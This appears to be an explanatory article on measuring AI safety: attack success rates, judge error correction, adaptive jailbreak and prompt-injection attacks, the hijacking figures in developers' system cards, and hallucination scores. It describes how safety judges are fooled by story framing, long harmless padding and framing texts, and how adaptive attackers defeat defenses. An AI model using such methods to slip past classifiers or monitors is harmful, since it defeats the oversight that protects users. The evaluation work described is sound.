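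Judges treat some models differently from others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, which found that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harmful behavior, an error they rarely made with other models. The same study used two judges to score its attack on Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Haiku looked safer under a judge with fixed rules, which gave success rates of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, but Sonnet looked safer under a ChatGPT judge, which gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

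### Correcting a reported rate

Anyone who knows a judge's two error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 0.5. For system A, it gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), also 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

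Calculating the judge's error rates requires responses that people have labeled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calculates the TPR as the share of human-labeled successes that the judge flagged, and the FPR as the share of human-labeled failures that it flagged. The labeled sample therefore needs enough successes and failures, including responses that the judge passed as safe. A team that labels only flagged responses can't calculate either rate, because it never sees the successes that the judge missed or the failures that it correctly passed.

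With only 100 labeled failures, the estimate of system B's FPR has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Even if the TPR is exactly right, the corrected rate could be anywhere between 41% and 57%.

The correction becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell successes from failures, because the denominator is then close to zero. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a reported rate of 50% stays at 50% after correction, but a reported rate of 52% becomes 70%. The formula can also give impossible rates. If the judge for system B reported 20%, the corrected rate would be −17%, which would suggest sampling error or error rates that don't apply to these responses.

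*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that testers can reuse a judge's error rates from one model on another only if the judge errs at the same rates on both. Correcting system A's 46% with system B's error rates would move it to 27%, much further from the true 50%. The simple formula also covers only single attempts, so it can't correct a best-of-K ASR without a further model of how errors accumulate across attempts.

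### How accurate are judges on real attacks?

Recent studies differ widely on how often automated judges agree with people about whether an attack succeeded. Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses, using the same language model for the five that need one. JADES, which divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each, was the most accurate on both sets. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 responses in the first set and 95.2% of the 330 in the second. HarmBench's classifier agreed on 88.3% of the first set. The JADES team created one of the sets, and the team for JailMeter, another of the six judges, created the other. A judge may share some assumptions with its own team's set, but JADES also beat JailMeter on the JailMeter team's set.

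High agreement with human labels can be easier to reach when most attacks fail. Only 73 of the 330 attacks in the second set succeeded, so a judge that called every attack a failure would be right 78% of the time. A judge called JailbreakBench reached 85.5% on this set. Mu's other figures imply that it counted about 55 of the 73 successes and 30 of the 257 failures as successes. Its 48 errors partly cancelled out, so it gave an attack success rate of 26%, compared with 22% from the human labels. A rate can therefore be nearly right even when many verdicts are wrong, but the errors may not cancel as much on another model.

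*A Coin Flip for Safety*, which covers five attacks on four open models and has 6,642 human labels, reports that judges are much less reliable. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges did only slightly better than chance. HarmBench's classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

The choice of which responses to label explains much of the contrast with Mu's results. To save effort, *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. That removed most of the obvious refusals and left the cases most likely to fool a judge. A judge that gets 900 easy responses right and guesses on 100 hard ones is 95% accurate overall, but the coin-flip figure applies only to the hard ones. The two studies also defined success differently. The annotators in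 *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether a model complied, regardless of whether its instructions would work.

The hard cases matter most for attacks that make many attempts, because even one false alarm can cause a failed attack to be counted as a success. The study corrects for this by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In its main example, this correction moved an attack that makes a very large number of attempts from the highest success rate to the lowest.

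That correction removes false alarms but doesn't restore missed successes. For system B, the precision is 450 out of 600, or 0.75, so the correction turns the reported 60% into 45%, not the true 50%. It helps detect inflated rates, but it can never raise a rate that is too low.

Adding more judges may not help, because in the same study the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong on some kinds of harmful request. Collecting several flagged responses to each request worked better, because it raised the chance that at least one was a real success.

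### The same content in a different style

A judge should give the same verdict when the style of a response changes but its content doesn't. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Know Thy Judge* with four safety classifiers and 100 responses, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote the responses as bullet points, news or stories, and human annotators confirmed that the rewriting hardly changed which ones were harmful.

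Rewriting responses as bullet points slightly improved every classifier's accuracy, but rewriting them as stories made HarmBench's classifier miss 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12% of the originals. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless responses when they were stories, so the share of all responses it flagged fell from 55% to 39%. A model that tends to answer in stories could therefore look considerably safer than an equally harmful model with a plainer style. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, caught almost all the harmful stories but wrongly flagged a few more harmless responses as stories than in their original form.

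Length had an even larger effect. When Eiras and colleagues added more and more harmless text to the responses, the share of harmful responses that HarmBench's classifier missed rose from 12% to 94%. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, missed every harmful response after a long harmless addition. These additions were deliberate attempts to fool the judge, so ordinary long answers may cause fewer errors. But Chouldechova and colleagues note that HarmBench's creators found lower attack success rates when models wrote longer responses. Extra text at the end seldom makes harmful instructions harmless, so judge error is a plausible explanation.

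Rewriting a response may subtly change its meaning. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this by leaving every response unchanged and adding a fixed piece of text before or after it. They used nine such texts, 600 responses and eight judges. They also ran most of the judges several times on the same input to see how often a verdict changed by chance.

The nine framing texts barely changed most judges' verdicts, but a few judges had serious weaknesses. One short text made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", although repeated runs on the original responses disagreed only 0.5% of the time. The same text changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Llama Guard 4 was most vulnerable to a different text, which changed 12.3% of its verdicts. None of the texts changed more than 1.2% of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, which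 is within its normal variation.

The grading instructions made a large difference. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter rubric, with instructions to ignore tone and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content, the error rate for the worst framing text fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original rubric also included a general instruction to judge content instead of tone, but that evidently wasn't enough. Taking a majority vote over three runs with the original rubric lowered the error rate only to 18.2%.

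The largest effects came from texts that added a claim as well as changing the tone, which arguably alters what the response says. Texts that changed only the tone altered 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. People checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed that 90 were errors by the judge, while the other ten came from mistakes in the benchmark's labels. The language models that used a rubric were all small or mid-sized, so stronger ones may do better.

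Zhou and colleagues recommend that testers repeat this procedure on the responses they are about to score and publish the share of verdicts that change. A buyer who sees an attack success rate of 5% could then tell whether the judge often misses harmful answers that begin with a respectable introduction.

### One scan, two judges

Companies often measure attack success with a vulnerability scanner, a program that sends a model many prepared attacks and reports a success rate for each category. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, a popular open-source scanner, and found that 82% of its built-in judges are fixed rules, such as searches for certain phrases.

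Researchers at Fujitsu ran 25 categories of attack on Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They used up to 100 prompts per category and repeated each scan three times, which produced about 23,000 responses. Garak's own judges and a judge based on the language model Grok-4.1 then scored the same responses, so any difference in the results came from the judges.

Garak's judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories. In six categories they disagreed on more than half, and in one on 97%. Disagreement doesn't always change the success rate, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. To find out which verdicts were better, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check each response in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. GPT-5.2 agreed with Garak's judges 72% of the time and with Grok 89% of the time. In the category for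 malware requests, the figures were 21% and 95%.

The researchers calculated from the remaining disagreement between Grok and GPT-5.2 that reported rates could be off by as much as 33 percentage points in either direction. This is close to a worst case, because a rate moves that far only if nearly all the errors go the same way.

To remedy this, they first compare two judges, have an independent model check the categories where the two disagree, and replace the scanner's judge only where the gain justifies the cost. Replacing the few worst judges raised agreement with GPT-5.2 from 72% to 81.9% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan. Agreement peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements. Replacing every judge cost $5.25 and lowered agreement to 89.3%, because Garak's simple rules did better in four categories. A majority vote of three language models reached 88.1%, slightly worse than Grok alone.

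The reference in all these comparisons is another language model, which may share some of Grok's mistakes. Erez and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's verdicts on 200 responses with labels assigned by one person, the study's first author, and found 93% agreement, with ten false alarms and four missed successes. The check supports replacing Garak's worst judges, where the differences are very large, but 200 labels across 25 categories are too few to estimate true and false positive rates for each category.

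## Does a low attack success rate mean that a model is robust?

Even with a clear counting rule and a perfect judge, an attack success rate is an average over the attacks in the test. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 different attacks on a model and two succeed, a rate of 0.2%. An attacker who finds one of those two can reuse it and may succeed almost every time. People who call a model robust usually mean that it withstands the best attack a determined opponent can find, and an average of 0.2% is weak evidence of that.

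### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Many published attack success rates come from fixed tests, in which the attacks are not adapted to the defense. An adaptive attacker studies the defense and changes the attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 recent defenses this way and got success rates above 90% for most of them, although the majority had rates near zero in their original evaluations.

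A fixed test uses attacks that somebody has already collected, often while attacking other models. Developers also know these attacks and keep improving a defense until it stops them. The resulting low rate is a fair estimate of how often attackers who copy from the same collection will succeed. But an adaptive attacker can choose from a far larger pool of possible attacks and keep only those that work. A thousand failed attacks are a tiny, non-random sample of that pool.

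*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defenses that protect AI agents from hijacking. It averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defense. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The gap on Llama 3.1 8B was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defenses that had done very well on the fixed test. Because adaptive attacks took so many resources to run, the researchers used only 40 cases per model. They chose these from cases where the model was vulnerable, so the rates are probably higher than on a typical set.

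Part of such a gap may have little to do with adaptation. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) also tested an attacker who never saw the model's replies and so couldn't learn from them. The figures below show how many of 100 harmful behaviors each attacker got from a Qwen model.

| | Fixed attacks | Attacker who can't see replies | Adaptive attacker |
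|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered defense | 11 | 41 | 48 |

With the defense in place, the adaptive attacker obtained 37 more behaviors than the fixed attacks did. The attacker who saw no replies obtained 30 more than the fixed attacks, so learning from the replies accounts for only seven of the 37. The fixed test seems to have been too easy mainly because its attacks were too few or too weak.

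Adaptive tests can also miss weaknesses, because a more skilled or patient attacker may succeed where the tester failed.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1% or higher, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%, and a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 successes in a million comparable attempts. For n attempts that all fail, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success.

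The bound can be much higher if the attempts aren't independent. If the 300 attempts were 30 tries at each of ten requests, and each request either always works or never does, the tester has only ten separate observations and the upper bound rises to 26%. A judge that misses half of the real successes would double the original bound to about 2%. The bound also holds only if future attempts resemble the ones in the test, so it doesn't cover an attacker who tries something different.

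The Decoder reported that browser agents using Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios, and that Anthropic considered the model nearly immune to hijacking in the company's own software. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what such agents encounter, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of scenarios.

### Forecasting rare failures

A tester can learn more from a small sample by measuring how close each failed query came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to a given query shows a particular behavior. Two queries may both fail when tried once, even though one would succeed in one of every thousand answers and the other in one of every billion.

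In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods, describes how the highest value in a sample tends to grow as the sample gets larger. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that it has the shape called Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, then assume a straight-line relationship between high scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them:

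score = −ln(−ln p)

ln(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1% have at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. A developer who saw no failures in the test could expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that works about once in 60 tries.

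Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful output or of a telling word in it. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which lets ordinary queries influence the forecast for extreme ones. The average errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

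| What they forecast | Gumbel method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is equivalent to a factor of 50. In the same experiment, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Results were better in some settings. For example, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within one order of magnitude. The Gumbel method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they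 give developers false confidence.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the researchers collected at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. Their forecasts of the highest probability that any query would elicit this information were off by 0.17 on average. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether that probability would exceed 0.5.

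Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even if no single query is particularly dangerous, because small chances add up over many queries just as they do over repeated attempts.

Their method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, so it doesn't cover attackers who change their approach after failing. Because it relies on ten scores, a few unusual queries can shift the forecast considerably. The deployments in the experiments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. The researchers hope the line continues to billions of queries, but this is untested.

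Later work has the same restriction. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were reliable, but both parts came from the same collection. Developers can use such forecasts to anticipate accidental failures and attackers who don't adapt, as long as the traffic stays similar.

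### Reading one developer's figures

Developers publish many of their safety tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports hijacking rates by number of attempts, by type of task, and with and without extra safeguards.

Gray Swan's fixed benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. The best model from another company reached 9.2% after 15. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competition participants had not targeted, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means every rate comes from attacks developed on other models.

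Fixed benchmarks can change too. The Decoder earlier reported attack success rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. In the September card, the rates are 4.8% and 6.5%. In the meantime, Gray Swan's benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the test setup also changed, so the higher rates don't show that the models became less robust.

Anthropic also had Gray Swan test its models in coding environments with an automated attacker, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios that had at least one success in brackets. Probes are filters that look for hijacking attempts in the material an agent reads.

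| Model, with thinking on | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. The models and scenarios were the same, so the change in attacker caused the reversal. Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate without probes in both tests, but that rate was about 65 times higher against the stronger attacker.

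Anthropic calls this a "deliberately permissive" threat model. The attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with every attempt. These differences are a reasonable argument against reading 56.87% as the risk to an ordinary user. But Anthropic also explains in the card that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes without targeting anyone in particular. At a success rate of 0.1% per inbox, that email would still hijack one agent on average.

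OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that use jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence of improvement on that set. The results can't be compared with Anthropic's figures, which measure attacks by outsiders who try to hijack an agent rather than by users who want the model to misbehave.

### The model and the system around it

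Most people use a model as part of a system that includes filters, monitoring and rules for suspending accounts, and these can vary between products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share an underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

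Some of these safeguards change which model answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters passed queries on certain topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average, and the filters sometimes catch harmless requests.

Such handovers were far more common in the coding tests of Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the test with the earlier attacker and about 64% in the test with the stronger one. Every successful attack in both tests came through Opus 4.8, so the stronger attacker's overall success rate of 56.87% implies that about 89% of the attempts that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

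A buyer of Fable 5.1 gets the whole system, so 56.87% is the relevant figure for this test without probes, though it mostly measures the weakness of Opus 4.8. The zero success rate for Fable 5.1 itself is also hard to interpret, because the filter decided which requests reached it, and these may have been the less dangerous ones. They also came from no more than 40 scenarios, so the rule of three (3/2,826) would give an upper bound that is far too low. The filter is meant to prevent misuse by users, but here it seems to have made hijacking by outsiders easier, because it sent so many requests to a vulnerable model. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

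The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The benefit of a filter therefore depends partly on how many attempts an attacker gets. With probes, the earlier attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts, and it succeeded within 200 attempts in 18 scenarios (45%). If later attempts work no better than early ones, an attacker limited to five attempts per scenario would succeed in at most about 10% of scenarios.

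Suspending accounts is one way to limit users' attempts to misuse a model. It does little against an outsider who plants instructions on a web page, because that person may not have an account.

Anthropic's strongest safeguards for browser agents combine the probes with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. In tests of 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded with these safeguards on. Without them, 29 attempts succeeded across ten scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the share of scenarios with a successful attack would be about 2.7% with the safeguards on. The attacks had also been developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is not evidence of how the safeguards would perform against an attacker who adapts to the full set.

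Developers can't calculate the combined failure rate of several defenses by multiplying their separate failure rates, because defenses often fail on the same requests. In the study of the layered defense, 73% of the behaviors that the adaptive attacker obtained despite one simple defense were also obtainable despite another.

Some protections don't rely on recognizing an attack. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system whose design prevents untrusted text from authorizing an action, however the model interprets that text. Adaptive attackers sometimes got the model to change its task or format, for example by answering with a haiku, but none could authorize an action. The guarantee covers only authority over actions, so a user could still receive a wrong or useless answer. For an agent with access to a bank account, such an answer is far less dangerous than an unauthorized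 payment.

Companies also look for misuse after release. OpenAI combines refusals and filters with later detection of harmful activity, and is stricter with accounts it considers high-risk. It claims that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, citing fixed offline tests and a program in which internal and external testers look for new jailbreaks and the company repairs what they find.

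Usage records can provide evidence that no test does, because they include real attackers. After a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, SecurityWeek reports, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to generate truly dangerous content. Such a review can find only misuse that the company's monitoring recognizes, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

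### What a low rate is good for

Low rates on fixed tests are still useful in practice. Many would-be attackers lack the skill or patience to develop new attacks, and a model that resists the known ones will stop most people who copy them. High rates are even more informative, because a model that fails against known attacks is not robust, and evaluators can establish that without an adaptive test.

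Fixed tests can also help developers choose between defenses. In the study of the layered defense, adaptive attacks raised the success rates but did not change the ranking of the defenses. On a second model, the layered defense again had the lowest rate, 11.7%, which was 36 percentage points below the rate without a defense. But rankings can change, as the reversal between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 shows, so a developer should repeat the most important comparisons with a strong adaptive attacker.

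Repeating the same test on each new version is a good way to catch regressions, because even a minor update can make a model less robust. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the attack success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% in the following point release. If each version had faced 1,000 independent attempts, the margins of error for the last two rates would be about 1.0 and 1.7 percentage points, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the rise.

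The same study shows why developers need to examine more than the overall attack success rate. Much of Fable 5's apparent advantage against adaptive attacks came from declining to engage with the prompts. For the type of attack that requires the fewest resources, the success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63% in the point release. The difference remained when the researchers counted only prompts that the models answered, so they regard the increase as a real loss of robustness.

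A model can also improve against one kind of attack while getting worse in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every hijacking test. But in tests of coding and computer-use agents, it refused malicious requests from users themselves at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. The better choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether a company worries more about poisoned web pages or about its own users.

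## How is a hallucination score computed?

A model can also mislead people who aren't trying to attack it. Researchers use "hallucination" for two faults of this kind, making a false statement about the world and departing from a text the model was given to work from.

Suppose a press release says a company was founded in 1998, when it was actually founded in 1989. A fact-checker would object to a summary that repeats 1998, because it is false even though it is faithful to the press release. Someone comparing summaries with the press release would object to one that silently changes the year to 1989, because it is unfaithful even though it is true.

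A model can be good at avoiding factual errors when it answers from memory but bad at avoiding unsupported claims about a supplied document, or the reverse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on four tasks for Google. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.1% of factual questions correctly from memory, but only 36.2% of its responses about a supplied document passed a check for unsupported claims. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 30.6% and 62.1%.

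### Short factual questions

The simplest way to test for false statements is to ask questions with one short, undisputed answer. A grading model compares each response with an answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from late 2024, popularized this design.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Google's revision of SimpleQA, keeps the design but corrects faults in the original. Some of SimpleQA's answer keys were wrong, so a right answer could count as a hallucination, and its questions leaned towards certain topics. According to Epoch AI's page on the revised test, it has 1,000 questions on subjects such as politics (18%), science and technology (16%) and sports (12%). Most answers are dates, people, numbers or places.

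The main score combines accuracy on all questions with attempted accuracy, the share of attempted questions that the model gets right:

F1 = 2 × accuracy × attempted accuracy / (accuracy + attempted accuracy)

A model that attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 50 right has an accuracy of 50% and an attempted accuracy of 83%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 62.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 55.6 on SimpleQA Verified when Google released the test.

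A more recent test of this kind is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources in six fields, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The original test had 6,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000, and each model answers each question once without tools.

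AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade, "partially correct". One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and saying it isn't certain counts as the model not attempting the question. The test also includes an instruction to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The same model may guess more often in a product that gives it different instructions.

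Artificial Analysis also subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones to get a net score between −100 and 100. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which measures the share of claims in a long answer that are supported by a source. They had models write biographies, split each one into short claims and checked every claim against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58%. Checking claims separately distinguishes a biography with one wrong date from one that is mostly invented, which a single verdict on the whole answer can't do.

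Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and taught at Oxford. An evaluator might count four claims here and find only the one about Oxford false, so the score is 75%. Another who counts the place and year of birth as one claim would give the same sentence 67%. The score also depends on the evidence, because an evaluator who checks only Wikipedia would count a true claim missing from it as unsupported. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind widened the evidence by having a language model check each claim with Google Search.

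*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests long answers and starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. The model must cite evidence in the text for its factual claims. An automated judge then searches the web repeatedly, and can retrieve full documents, to check whether the evidence supports what the model wrote. A true statement can fail if its citation doesn't support it, so the test measures something between truth and faithfulness.

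The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test that turns each question into a three-turn conversation, because early errors can cause later ones. Another model writes the two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate, at about 30%, while GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search had a rate of 38.2%.

### Checking an answer against its source

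Tests of faithfulness give the model a text and ignore whether the text is true. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has run a leaderboard for summaries since 2023. The current version works in three steps:

1. The model receives an article from a private collection, with an instruction to summarize it.
2. HHEM, a classifier that Vectara trained to detect hallucinations, gives the summary a score between 0 and 1.
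3. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the leaderboard reports how often this happens.

If 80 of 1,000 summaries score below 0.5, the hallucination rate is 8%. Each summary below that threshold counts once, whether it contains one invented figure or ten.

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced a broader test, FACTS Grounding, in which models summarize, rewrite, or answer questions about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. The prompts instruct the model to use only the information supplied. Cheng and colleagues kept the same prompts for the current version but replaced the judges, so the same response may score differently in the two versions.

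Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, now judge each response separately, because a model tends to favor its own output. A judge rejects a response if it finds even one claim that needs support and lacks it. The program then averages the two judges' pass rates. If one judge passes 72% of a model's responses and the other 68%, the score at this stage is 70%.

A model could do well at this stage by saying almost nothing. In one example from the FACTS paper, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report, and the model replies that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". The report supports this reply, but the user learns little from it. The judges therefore also check whether each response properly addresses the request, and count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. As a result, one minus this score includes evasive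 answers as well as hallucinations.

### Disagreement among samples

All of these methods check an answer against something, such as an answer key, a document or the web, whereas semantic entropy needs only the model. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford described it in *Nature* in 2024, building on work from the previous year. It is based on the idea that a model that makes up an answer will probably make up a different one if asked again.

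The evaluator asks the same question several times, with a setting that lets the answers vary. A language model then groups answers that mean the same thing, by testing whether each one implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, then:

semantic entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all groups)

Suppose a model is asked ten times when a railway opened. Six answers give 1863 in various wordings, three give 1868 and one gives 1870. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten gave different years. Answers are grouped by meaning because "1863" and "It opened in 1863" are different strings of tokens, and a measure based on wording alone would count them as disagreement.

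Farquhar and colleagues found that, averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. They also applied the method to biographies by splitting them into claims and having the model answer questions about each claim.

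This method can't detect consistent mistakes. If a model's answer is always that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its semantic entropy is 0. The score therefore estimates uncertainty, and is more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for measuring how many answers are false. The method also requires generating several answers to every question, which takes a lot of computation. Later in 2024, Jannik Kossen and colleagues reduced the computation needed by training a simple detector to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activity during a single answer.

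### Three denominators

The hallucination rate depends on what the evaluator divides by, even when everyone agrees on which answers are wrong. Suppose two models, B and C, answer the same 100 questions.

| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 9 |
| Abstentions | 40 | 1 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 10% | 9% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 17% | 9% |
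| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 20% | 90% |

Model C looks slightly better if the evaluator divides by all questions, clearly better if they divide by attempted questions, and far worse if they divide by questions it didn't answer correctly. Published scores use all three denominators.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions, including those the model declined to answer. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. OpenAI calls the percentage of wrong answers the error rate and equates it with the rate of hallucination. For FACTS Parametric, their test of answers from memory, Cheng and colleagues report attempted accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number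 of questions attempted. Subtracting that figure from 100% gives the share of attempts that were wrong.

AA-Omniscience uses the last denominator in the table. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

Partially correct answers count in the denominator but not in the numerator. If the grader reclassified five of model B's ten wrong answers as partially correct, the model's hallucination rate would fall from 20% to 10%.

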